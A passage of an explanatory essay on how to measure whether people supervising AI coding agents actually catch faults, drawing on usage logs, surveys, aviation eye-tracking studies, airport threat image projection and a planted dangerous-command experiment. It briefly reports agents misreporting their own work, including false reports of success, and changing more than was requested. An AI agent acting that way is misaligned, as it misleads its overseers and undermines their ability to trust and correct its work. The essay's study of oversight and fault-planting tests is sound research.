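The calculation treats every session as either fully manual or fully auto-approved, but many users approve only some kinds of command in advance. It also treats the two rates as describing the same groups of new and experienced users, although Anthropic reports them at slightly different levels of experience.

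The calculation also has to assume that manual and auto-approved sessions have the same number of turns, because Anthropic measured auto-approve as a share of sessions and interruptions as a share of turns. If auto-approved sessions had twice as many turns, the switch to auto-approve couldn't explain the whole rise in interruptions, because the manual interruption rate would have to be below zero. If they had half as many, the interruption rates would have to be 1.8% in manual sessions and 30.6% in auto-approved ones.

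The switch probably accounts for part of the rise, since some difference is likely, though a 21-fold difference seems large. Even if the switch accounted for all of the rise, experienced users wouldn't necessarily be inattentive, because someone who interrupts a fifth of all turns is paying some attention. But the rise would then be no evidence that their instincts had improved. Anthropic could test whether they had by following the same users over time and reporting their interruption rates separately for each approval setting.

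Records from after August 14, 2026 need to be read differently, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans that day. A session without approval prompts used to suggest that the user had changed a setting, but it may now mean only that the user kept the default. Auto mode also blocks some dangerous actions before they run, so users have fewer reasons to interrupt.

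### When fewer interventions are a good sign

Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as people getting better results with less need to intervene.

The explanation is plausible, but the count alone would also fit a loss of attention. Suppose an agent makes 10 faults in a session and the supervisor intervenes in the five she catches. If the agent improves and makes only six faults, she will intervene three times without becoming any less careful. If it still makes 10 faults but she catches only 30%, she will also intervene three times. For the employees, the higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved. So an organization can't judge its supervisors by whether they intervene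 more or less than they used to.

Interruptions are also a small share of people's objections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, analyzed almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A developer who lets the agent finish and then sends it back to fix a mistake would look passive in a record of interruptions.

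Developers objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code as when they shared the writing or wrote it themselves. Interruption rates also varied little, from 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign that people who rely fully on the agent aren't entirely passive. That seems right, although a developer can report a crash without having watched the agent write the code.

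The interruption rate in these sessions also stayed stable over time. Each month's rate mixes new and experienced users, so the stable rate is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people interrupt more with experience but doesn't independently confirm it.

Larger collections of logs share a more basic limitation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 cases of misalignment between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions, some of them from the first release of SWE-chat. They counted a case only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation, so the total leaves out faults that developers missed or fixed themselves without comment.

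Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of such cases declined over time. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, but developers may also have noticed fewer of them. The share of recorded cases in which the agent misreported its own work grew, and a false report of success could lead a developer not to object.

### What domain experts do differently

Someone can use a coding agent hundreds of times and still know little about a given task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures knowledge of the task instead of time with the tool. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew which rules a Python script had to enforce and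 caught a case it handled wrongly.

A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command, while a typical instruction from an expert led to about 12. Selective supervisors would let the agent do more between instructions, as the experts did, but people who had stopped paying attention might too. What happened when the work went wrong is more useful for telling them apart.

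Anthropic counted a session as troubled if it showed strong evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. Of these sessions, 15% of the experts' and 4% of the novices' ended in success verified by firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, while everyone else abandoned between 5% and 7%.

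Anthropic adjusted these outcomes for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation. Similar adjustments reduce the difference in delegation between novices and experts. Each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions per instruction, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment. Evidently, some of the unadjusted gap reflects differences in the tasks experts bring, as well as in their habits.

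The better recovery is encouraging, but the comparison is partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. A user who supervised a session well was therefore more likely to get a high rating for it. A rating made before the session, perhaps from a test of the user's knowledge, would better show whether expertise improves supervision.

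The study also counted trouble only when it left signs in the transcript, so it can show that experts recover better from a failed test, but not that they notice a silent fault that nobody mentions. Most of the benefit came from basic competence. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or above.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

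A survey of 203 developers was less reassuring than the usage data. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how they review an agent's code and, separately, how they approve its actions. The difference matters because an agent can write a flawless program and still do harm that never appears in the code, such as reading a password file or sending data to an outside server.

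About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these 105 people, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a weak predictor of how closely someone looks at permission requests.

Some of these approvals are probably sensible. The 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. Developers were somewhat more careful when the stakes were high. Of all respondents who gave a rating, 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, which is still a lot for an action that can expose a company's passwords. The share was 36% for access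 to the internet, external services or connected tools.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or other safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for the seven types of action, which made 77 pairs. In 48 of them, developers who allowed more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, with weak to moderate correlations (0.16 to 0.43). In another 110 comparisons, greater autonomy was never significantly associated with using a safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access.

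Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, but the two groups may have differed in some other way that explains it.

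These findings challenge Anthropic's idea of active monitoring but don't refute it. Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of them may pay little attention to permission requests because they watch the work itself, and propose testing this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both, and many people probably do one or the other depending on the task.

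People who supervise an agent closely may still watch for only some kinds of problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may just be rarer than misunderstandings. But a developer can also follow closely whether the agent is building the right feature and overlook a command that exposes customer data. Her frequent interruptions would be good evidence that she notices misunderstandings but poor evidence that she notices risky commands.

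The survey data is all self-reported. The researchers excluded many submissions that looked careless or fraudulent, and kept 203 of 583. The survey is better for comparing habits within the same group than for estimating how common they are among developers in general.

### Rejecting plans but not permission prompts

Many people who approve nearly every permission prompt evidently object more readily to other things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. If users approved whatever appeared on the screen, both rates should be similarly low. The difference suggests that they reserve their objections for plans, which shape the rest of the work.

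The logs that Baumann and colleagues studied show a similar concentration. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to hand over a finished plan, although such hand-overs made up 0.1% of its actions. This is a good moment to object, because the agent hasn't changed any code yet and the user loses only the time it spent planning.

Plans also give reviewers more information than most approval prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative material that agents show for approval, and raw single-line commands as the least. Most approval prompts in current products show such commands. Consistent with this, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. The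 rejection rate for prompts may therefore be low partly because the prompts explain so little.

None of this shows that users reject the right plans. Suppose 30 of 100 plans are flawed and a user rejects 39. She might reject all 30 flawed plans and nine sound ones, which would be excellent. Or she might reject 12 flawed plans and 27 sound ones, about 40% of each kind, which would show no ability to tell them apart. Many rejections may also have nothing to do with flaws, since a plan often makes people realize that they want something else.

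The low rate for prompts is just as ambiguous, since most commands are harmless. The figures also combine all users, and those who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't. Rejection rates can show where people object, but measuring how well people detect faults requires known faults, as when Anthropic planted a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers.

### Records worth keeping

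An organization can learn more from its records if it counts objections to high-risk and routine requests separately. Suppose a supervisor handles 40 high-risk requests and 960 routine ones. She rejects six of the high-risk requests (15%) and 24 of the routine ones (2.5%). Her overall approval rate is 97%, but she is six times as likely to object when the risk is high. A supervisor who rejected 3% of each kind would have the same approval rate but would be no more likely to object to a high-risk request than to a routine one.

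Whoever sorts the requests by risk shouldn't know how the supervisor answered, or they may label a request as risky because she rejected it. High-risk requests are also few. Six rejections out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%, so a small difference between two supervisors could be due to chance. Standing permissions also complicate comparisons, because two people with the same approval rate may have seen very different sets of requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking.

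Records should include a reason for each objection, because the action alone doesn't reveal it. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch acknowledges that its usage data can't distinguish someone who interrupts an agent from someone who adds context. A refusal can be just as unclear, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only have been tired or in a hurry. Giving a reason takes time, so people may tolerate no more than a single click on "wrong file," "too risky," "too slow" or "changed my mind."

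The timing of an interruption can help show whether a supervisor was paying attention, provided the record also shows when the first sign of trouble appeared. If an agent starts editing the wrong part of a program at its 12th action, a supervisor who stops it at the 14th has probably noticed the edit. One who stops it at the 60th, after the program has crashed, may have noticed only the crash. A single late interruption is weak evidence, but a supervisor who consistently interrupts long after visible warnings probably isn't watching for them.

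Finally, somebody has to check how the approved work turned out, and the choice of outcome can change the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues compared cases where agents wrote almost all of the code that developers saved with cases where people and agents shared the writing. More of the agents' lines survived when agents wrote almost everything (65.0%, compared with 55.9%), but a program that detects security weaknesses also found more new ones in that code (0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15). The researchers note that more code may survive because people examine it less.

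A random audit of approved steps can turn such outcomes into an estimate of the hit rate. Suppose a supervisor stops 20 faulty steps out of 5,000, and an auditor then checks 200 of the 4,980 steps she let through and finds two faults. This 1% rate suggests that she missed about 50 faults and caught 20 of about 70, a hit rate of about 29%. With only two faults in the sample, the true hit rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%. The auditor can narrow this range by checking more steps, especially risky ones, as long as the calculation weights each kind of step by its true share of the total.

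## What eye movements and response times can show

An audit of approved steps can show which faults a supervisor missed, but not whether she never looked at them or looked and saw nothing wrong. Researchers try to tell which happened with eye trackers, which use cameras to work out, many times a second, where a person is looking.

The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, a pause called a fixation, then jump to another. Researchers analyze these pauses by dividing a display into areas of interest, such as the altimeter and the airspeed indicator. A dwell is one uninterrupted visit to an area, and a transition is a move from one area to another.

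| Measure | What it may suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Large share of time on one area | The area matters to her | It is hard to read |
| Short dwell | She takes in the information quickly | She glanced without taking it in |
| Long dwell | She is thinking about what she sees | She is thinking about something else |
| Long gap between dwells | She is neglecting the area | Nothing there was likely to change |
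| Many transitions between two areas | She is comparing them | They are next to each other |
| Look just after a signal changes | She noticed the change | She was about to look anyway |

Most inferences in the middle column assume that people think about whatever they are looking at. *Visual scan patterns reflect to human computer interactions* (2019) traces this "eye-mind assumption" to Just and Carpenter, who proposed in 1976 that there is no appreciable lag between looking at something and processing it.

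Mumaw and Billman explain in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that the assumption often fails in a cockpit. A pilot can stare at an instrument while thinking about a vacation or listening to a complicated radio message. She can also notice a fast-changing altitude reading, or her colleague reaching for a lever, out of the corner of her eye. Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean reviewing more thoroughly, either. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

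### How experienced pilots scan their instruments

*Visual Scanning and Pilot Expertise* (Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer, 1997) recorded the eye movements of 12 expert and 12 novice pilots on a simulated flight whose seven segments called for different combinations of changes in heading, altitude and airspeed. The experts looked at most instruments more often than the novices did, but for less time on each visit, and adapted more flexibly when the task changed. This suggests that skilled supervision doesn't simply mean looking at less.

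The experts also looked more often than the novices at values that were staying constant. An occasional look lets a pilot notice if a value that should stay constant has changed. Under Senders's rule, which matches how often pilots look at a value to how fast it changes, they would hardly ever look at such values.

*Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021) compared 16 airline pilots, who each had at least 1,600 flight hours, to 16 novices from an aerospace engineering school who had never flown. Each participant landed a simulated Airbus A320 by hand three times. During two landings, they also had to call out the distance to the runway at regular intervals.

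| Average per landing | Pilots | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a dwell | 1.10 seconds | 1.51 seconds |
| Number of dwells | 188 | 137.5 |
| Transition entropy | 1.56 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Deviation from the required speed | 2.7 knots | 5.5 knots |
| Missed distance calls (two landings only) | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a total looking time of about 207 seconds for the pilots and 208 for the novices, out of the 233 seconds analyzed. The pilots therefore looked for about as long as the novices, but in shorter and more frequent visits, so they could update their knowledge of each instrument more often.

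Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where someone will look next:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of transitions that start from area i, and p(j|i) is the probability that the next area is j. A pilot who only alternates between two instruments has an entropy of zero, because each look determines the next. If the next look is equally likely to land on any of four instruments, the entropy is 2 bits. The pilots' 1.56 bits are equivalent to an even choice among about 2.9 areas, and the novices' 1.22 bits to an even choice among about 2.3.

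Lounis and colleagues had expected the pilots to scan in a more regular pattern, which would have meant lower entropy. The novices mostly shifted their gaze among the main flight instruments, while the pilots looked at more of the cockpit. In the landing without distance calls, the pilots' most common three-step sequence was from the window to the engine and systems display and back, which they made about 17 times on average.

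High entropy doesn't identify an expert, though, since calling out distances raised it in both groups. Lounis and colleagues note that a low number of transitions can also have different causes, such as an efficient search or a driver who watches the road and forgets the mirrors. A computer model used transitions to tell the pilots from the novices with about 92% accuracy, but this separated people by experience, not by attention. Telling an attentive pilot from an equally experienced one who is daydreaming would be a harder test.

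These results also come from flying by hand, which demands constant looking, so they don't imply that someone supervising a slow automated process should look at everything every few seconds. Even in aviation, researchers lack a full standard for good scanning. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the US aviation regulator, found significant gaps in what is known about effective scanning across flight phases and events.

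### Experienced pilots and the wrong autopilot mode

Experienced people can scan efficiently and still neglect an important signal, as Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens showed in a 2007 study of pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, created several problems with the automation, and afterwards tested the pilots' understanding of it.

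One problem involved the autopilot's vertical navigation, which has several modes. In VNAV PTH mode, the aircraft follows its programmed path and starts descending at the planned point. In VNAV ALT mode, it stays at its current altitude. The researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, so it would not descend unless the pilot changed the mode.

Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain the failure.

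The nine may have looked without registering the letters, or they may have read them correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible. Eye tracking can't distinguish between them, so the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge. A more conspicuous display might help with the first problem but not with the second.

Throughout the simulated flight, the pilots monitored basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Boeing research quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation article (2008) also found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, although a green box briefly highlights each one.

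With only twenty pilots, the true share who would have corrected the mode could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The researchers also created the problem artificially, so the result doesn't show how often pilots make such mistakes on real flights. But it is strong evidence that experience with a system doesn't guarantee attention to the right signal. In terms of the SEEV model, a mode display seldom changes but can be very important, and these pilots evidently gave its importance too little weight.

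### Looking without noticing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who looked at the right information and still accepted wrong advice. Their participants, engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could check it against readings such as tank levels and flow rates, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew which readings each student had opened.

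In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid. The researchers had warned them that it could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. It diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had first opened every reading needed to detect the error. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students working without the aid got it right.

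The students who caught the error had not checked noticeably more of the necessary readings than those who missed it. While the aid was reliable, both groups took about the same time per reading. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down, while the others continued at their usual pace.

Over time, the students had stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. This looks like selective supervision, and Manzey and colleagues describe it as an improvement in efficiency. But some students had evidently come to open the essential readings out of routine, without thinking about them.

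The second experiment tested this explanation with 88 other students. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who worked with the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| – without opening all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
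| – after opening all of them | 11 | 5 |

Of the five students in the last row, four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted its advice anyway. By contrast, four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

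Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing." It resembles a well-known experiment in which almost half of the people concentrating on one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Memory could explain some of the wrong answers, since a student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then remembered a value that fit the diagnosis. Even so, someone judging only by which readings people opened would have concluded that 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked it properly.

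### What a fast or slow approval means

Most organizations can't track their supervisors' eyes, but they can record how long each approval takes. A very short time can show that a supervisor didn't read the whole request. For example, a 60-word permission request takes 15 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute and six seconds at an extremely fast 600, so someone who approves it after one second hasn't read it all.

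Eye movements give a similar limit. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports average rates of 147 to 167 fixations a minute in an experiment with a coding agent, or two to three a second. One second is enough to recognize a familiar command or find a file name, but not to read 60 words.

A one-second approval therefore doesn't prove inattention. The supervisor may have checked the one feature that matters, or she may have approved the agent's plan earlier and recognized this step as part of it. Response time is also measured only from when the request appears on her screen, so it leaves out any earlier reading of the agent's output that may have told her what the request would be.

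A slow approval is even harder to interpret. If a request waits 20 minutes, the supervisor may have investigated it thoroughly or been away from the desk. Long pauses can be a good sign, as in the coding experiment, where people who caught a hidden defect took longer and spent more of that time not typing. But a group that usually works faster doesn't necessarily make more mistakes. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students whose aid could also carry out the repair took about 21 seconds to identify a fault while the aid was reliable, compared with 28 for the others. They accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often, although the groups, with only 14 students each, could easily have been too small to reveal a difference.

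Response times become more informative when an analyst compares one person's times across different requests. For someone who reads everything, the time should rise with the length of the request:

response time = a + b × number of words

where a is the time needed to notice the request and press a key, and b is the reading time per word, or 0.25 seconds at 240 words a minute. If a is one second, a 20-word request should take six seconds and a 60-word request 16. If b is close to zero, the supervisor isn't reading to the end. She may be checking only the file name, much as practiced participants in the letter-string experiment stopped reading the redundant letters, or she may be checking nothing.

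The analyst can distinguish these two possibilities by comparing requests of the same length that differ in a diagnostic cue. If a supervisor usually answers in two seconds but takes nine when the request names an unfamiliar file, she has probably noticed the file name. If she still takes two seconds, she may have missed it, or recognized at once that the file was harmless. A change of pace doesn't show that her decision was right.

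### Why a missing look is stronger evidence than a look

The 747-400 results give a rough idea of how strongly looking at the mode display indicates that a pilot dealt with the problem. Nine of the 16 pilots who didn't ensure the right mode (56%) had looked at the display. If all four who did ensure it had also looked, pilots who dealt with the problem were only about 1.8 times as likely to have looked as those who didn't. On that assumption, just four of the 13 pilots who looked dealt with the problem, and none of the seven who didn't look did.

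If a warning appears in only one place and the supervisor doesn't look there before the deadline, an investigator can usually conclude that she didn't act on it. There are exceptions. For example, she may have noticed the change in her peripheral vision or heard about it from a colleague. Gaze records can also show that a supervisor looks at an agent too seldom, even if nothing goes wrong, such as when she should look every 16 minutes but regularly leaves it for an hour.

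Neither gaze nor response times can establish that a supervisor understood what she saw or would have recognized a fault. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures, such as briefly hiding the display and asking for the current value of a reading. This tests what the supervisor has noticed, but may also lead her to monitor the display just to be ready for the next question. They suggest the best evidence may be an appropriate control action, because a pilot who takes one has probably noticed the problem and understood it. An investigator can collect that evidence only when something requires the supervisor to act.

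## Testing a supervisor with planted faults

To find out whether a supervisor will act when something goes wrong, an organization can plant a fault, which means inserting a harmless imitation of one into the system's work without warning. This is the most direct test of supervision, because whoever plants the fault knows the true state of the system at that moment and can see whether the supervisor's actions depend on it.

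### Choosing and scoring the planted steps

If every planted fault is blatant, the test shows whether the supervisor is looking at the screen but not much about her judgment. A better test also includes silent faults and steps that look odd but are harmless. Someone who supervises a coding agent might get these:

| Planted step | Example | Response of a good selective supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fault with a visible cue | The agent asks to delete a folder unrelated to the task | Stops the agent or asks why |
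| Silent fault | Billing code passes its tests but ignores refunds | Tries a refund before releasing the code |
| Harmless but unusual step | The agent asks to read an unfamiliar file that the task really needs | Finds out what the file is and allows the request |

The test includes the harmless steps because a supervisor could otherwise score very well by refusing everything unfamiliar. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, ran into this problem when they planted wrong lines in a code-completion tool that 55 programming students used in class. A student who needed a counter to go up might get a line that made it go down. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of them were probably careless, but a student who accepts hardly any suggestions will avoid the wrong ones without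 judging any of them. Ten of the 55 never accepted a suggestion unchanged with the tab key. A fairer score would compare how often each student accepted wrong suggestions with how often they accepted right ones.

A good supervisor can do badly on a test with silent faults because she deliberately leaves low-risk steps unread. The organization should therefore decide before the test which faults a competent supervisor should catch, and by when. The rule for inspecting a single step can help, since it weighs the average loss an inspection prevents against the effort it takes.

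A planted fault must also do no harm if the supervisor approves it. The software can discard the planted step, or the agent can work on a copy of the program. She should learn soon afterwards that it was a test, so that she doesn't build on the false step or spend time investigating it.

Supervisors can know that tests happen, as long as they don't know when. Hutchison and colleagues gave their students no warning, because a warning would have defeated the purpose, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. Planted faults should also be rare, because people detect faults better when faults are common.

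The score should cover detection, false alarms and the relevance of any checks. A fault counts as detected only if the supervisor stopped or questioned it before it would have done harm. Looking inside the folder that the agent is about to delete is a relevant check, but asking the agent whether it is sure usually isn't.

### How many faults to plant

A single planted fault is weak evidence about an individual supervisor. Someone who catches 80% of faults will miss it one time in five, and someone who catches only 14% will catch it about one time in seven.

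Suppose that a supervisor has the same chance, h, of catching each of n planted faults, and that the results are independent. The probability that she catches exactly k of them is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × hᵏ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With five faults and a hit rate of 80%, her probabilities of catching exactly three, four and five are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so she passes about 94% of the time if the pass mark is three.

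| True hit rate | Chance of catching at least 3 of 5 | Chance of catching at least 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 30% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

Five planted faults are enough to tell a good supervisor from one who has nearly stopped looking, but not to judge someone in between, since a person who catches half of all faults passes the test half the time.

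A supervisor who catches none of the planted faults hasn't necessarily stopped looking altogether. The probability of zero catches is (1 − h)ⁿ. For someone with a hit rate of 80%, this is about 1 in 3,000 with five faults, so the result practically rules out that level of skill. But someone who catches a third of all faults would score zero 13% of the time. The highest hit rate that is reasonably compatible with zero catches, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

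h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 45% for five faults, 26% for ten, 14% for 20 and 6% for 50. For larger numbers, 3/n is a good approximation.

These calculations fail if the planted faults are too similar. If all five involve the same unfamiliar command, a supervisor may miss them all for the same reason, and her employer would learn little more from five results than from one.

The test can also set a pass mark for harmless steps. Suppose it adds five harmless but odd-looking steps and allows at most one refusal. Someone who refuses half of all odd-looking steps at random would catch enough faults half the time but would pass both parts only 9% of the time. A supervisor who catches 80% of faults and refuses 5% of harmless but odd-looking steps would pass both parts 92% of the time.

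### Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Airports have used planted faults for more than twenty years. In a system called threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the screener gets a message after detecting a planted image, missing one, or raising an alarm when there was none. If there was a planted image, the screener then examines the bag again without it. If there wasn't, someone searches the bag.

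In the European Union, screeners who detect too few of the planted images must take extra training. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a similar monthly rule at American airports, where the required percentage is secret.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags. To measure how consistent the scores were, the researchers split each screener's results in half and checked how well the halves agreed across screeners. The resulting measure, reliability, is zero if the differences between screeners' scores are entirely due to chance and one if they are entirely real.

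A screener had to see roughly 100 planted images for her score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training, experts recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A score based on five images would have a reliability of only about 0.1, according to the formula Buser and colleagues used to relate reliability to the number of images.

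This is consistent with the calculation for five planted faults, because most screeners detected a large majority of the images and the scores had to separate people of fairly similar skill. Five faults can distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 14%, but are nearly useless for ranking two attentive people.

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 also doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189. Scores had risen toward the maximum, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the stored pictures. An organization that reuses its planted faults has the same difficulty telling skill from recognition.

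Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images, so the planted-image score shouldn't be read as the share of real threats a screener would catch.

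One reason is that the planted images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

Flaws in the planted images seem to matter less than how easy the bags are to search. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to spot, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would have raised the share of planted images missed at the airport only from 11.7% to 12.8%. When they left out threats in simple, uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell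 by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that a fault planted in an AI agent's work should look like a real fault and appear where real faults would be hard to notice.

The airport's system also didn't count false alarms separately. It recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of a high hit rate came from the screeners' sensitivity and how much from their readiness to reject bags.

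A testing program can also lapse without anyone noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013. Officials said that they had to turn the system off on some new machines because of incompatible software, and that staff hadn't always uploaded results from older ones.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported an experiment with planted faults in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic also describes as developers, to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving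 the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattentive approval than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer was known each time. The decline also fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after many uneventful ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Only those who answered many prompts could see it late, and they may have been clicking faster from the start.

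With one fault per person, the experiment also can't show how skill varied among testers. The average catch rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching the command, or that 17% of them were skilled supervisors who caught 80% of such commands and the rest caught none. Planting five faults per person could distinguish these cases. If passing required catching at least three, about 2% of testers would pass in the first case and about 16% in the second.

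Anthropic didn't compare the testers with experts or with people working on their own programs. A strange command might surprise a developer more in a project she knows, and she would have more to lose there. A tester may reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment is worth protecting, so the figure could be too low for ordinary work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

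Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers either. If they refused about 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. That is better than random clicking but far below the 3.3 of the skilled supervisor in the earlier invented example.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, where they would have been most useful. They caught six of those 116, or about 5%, so combining the two would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

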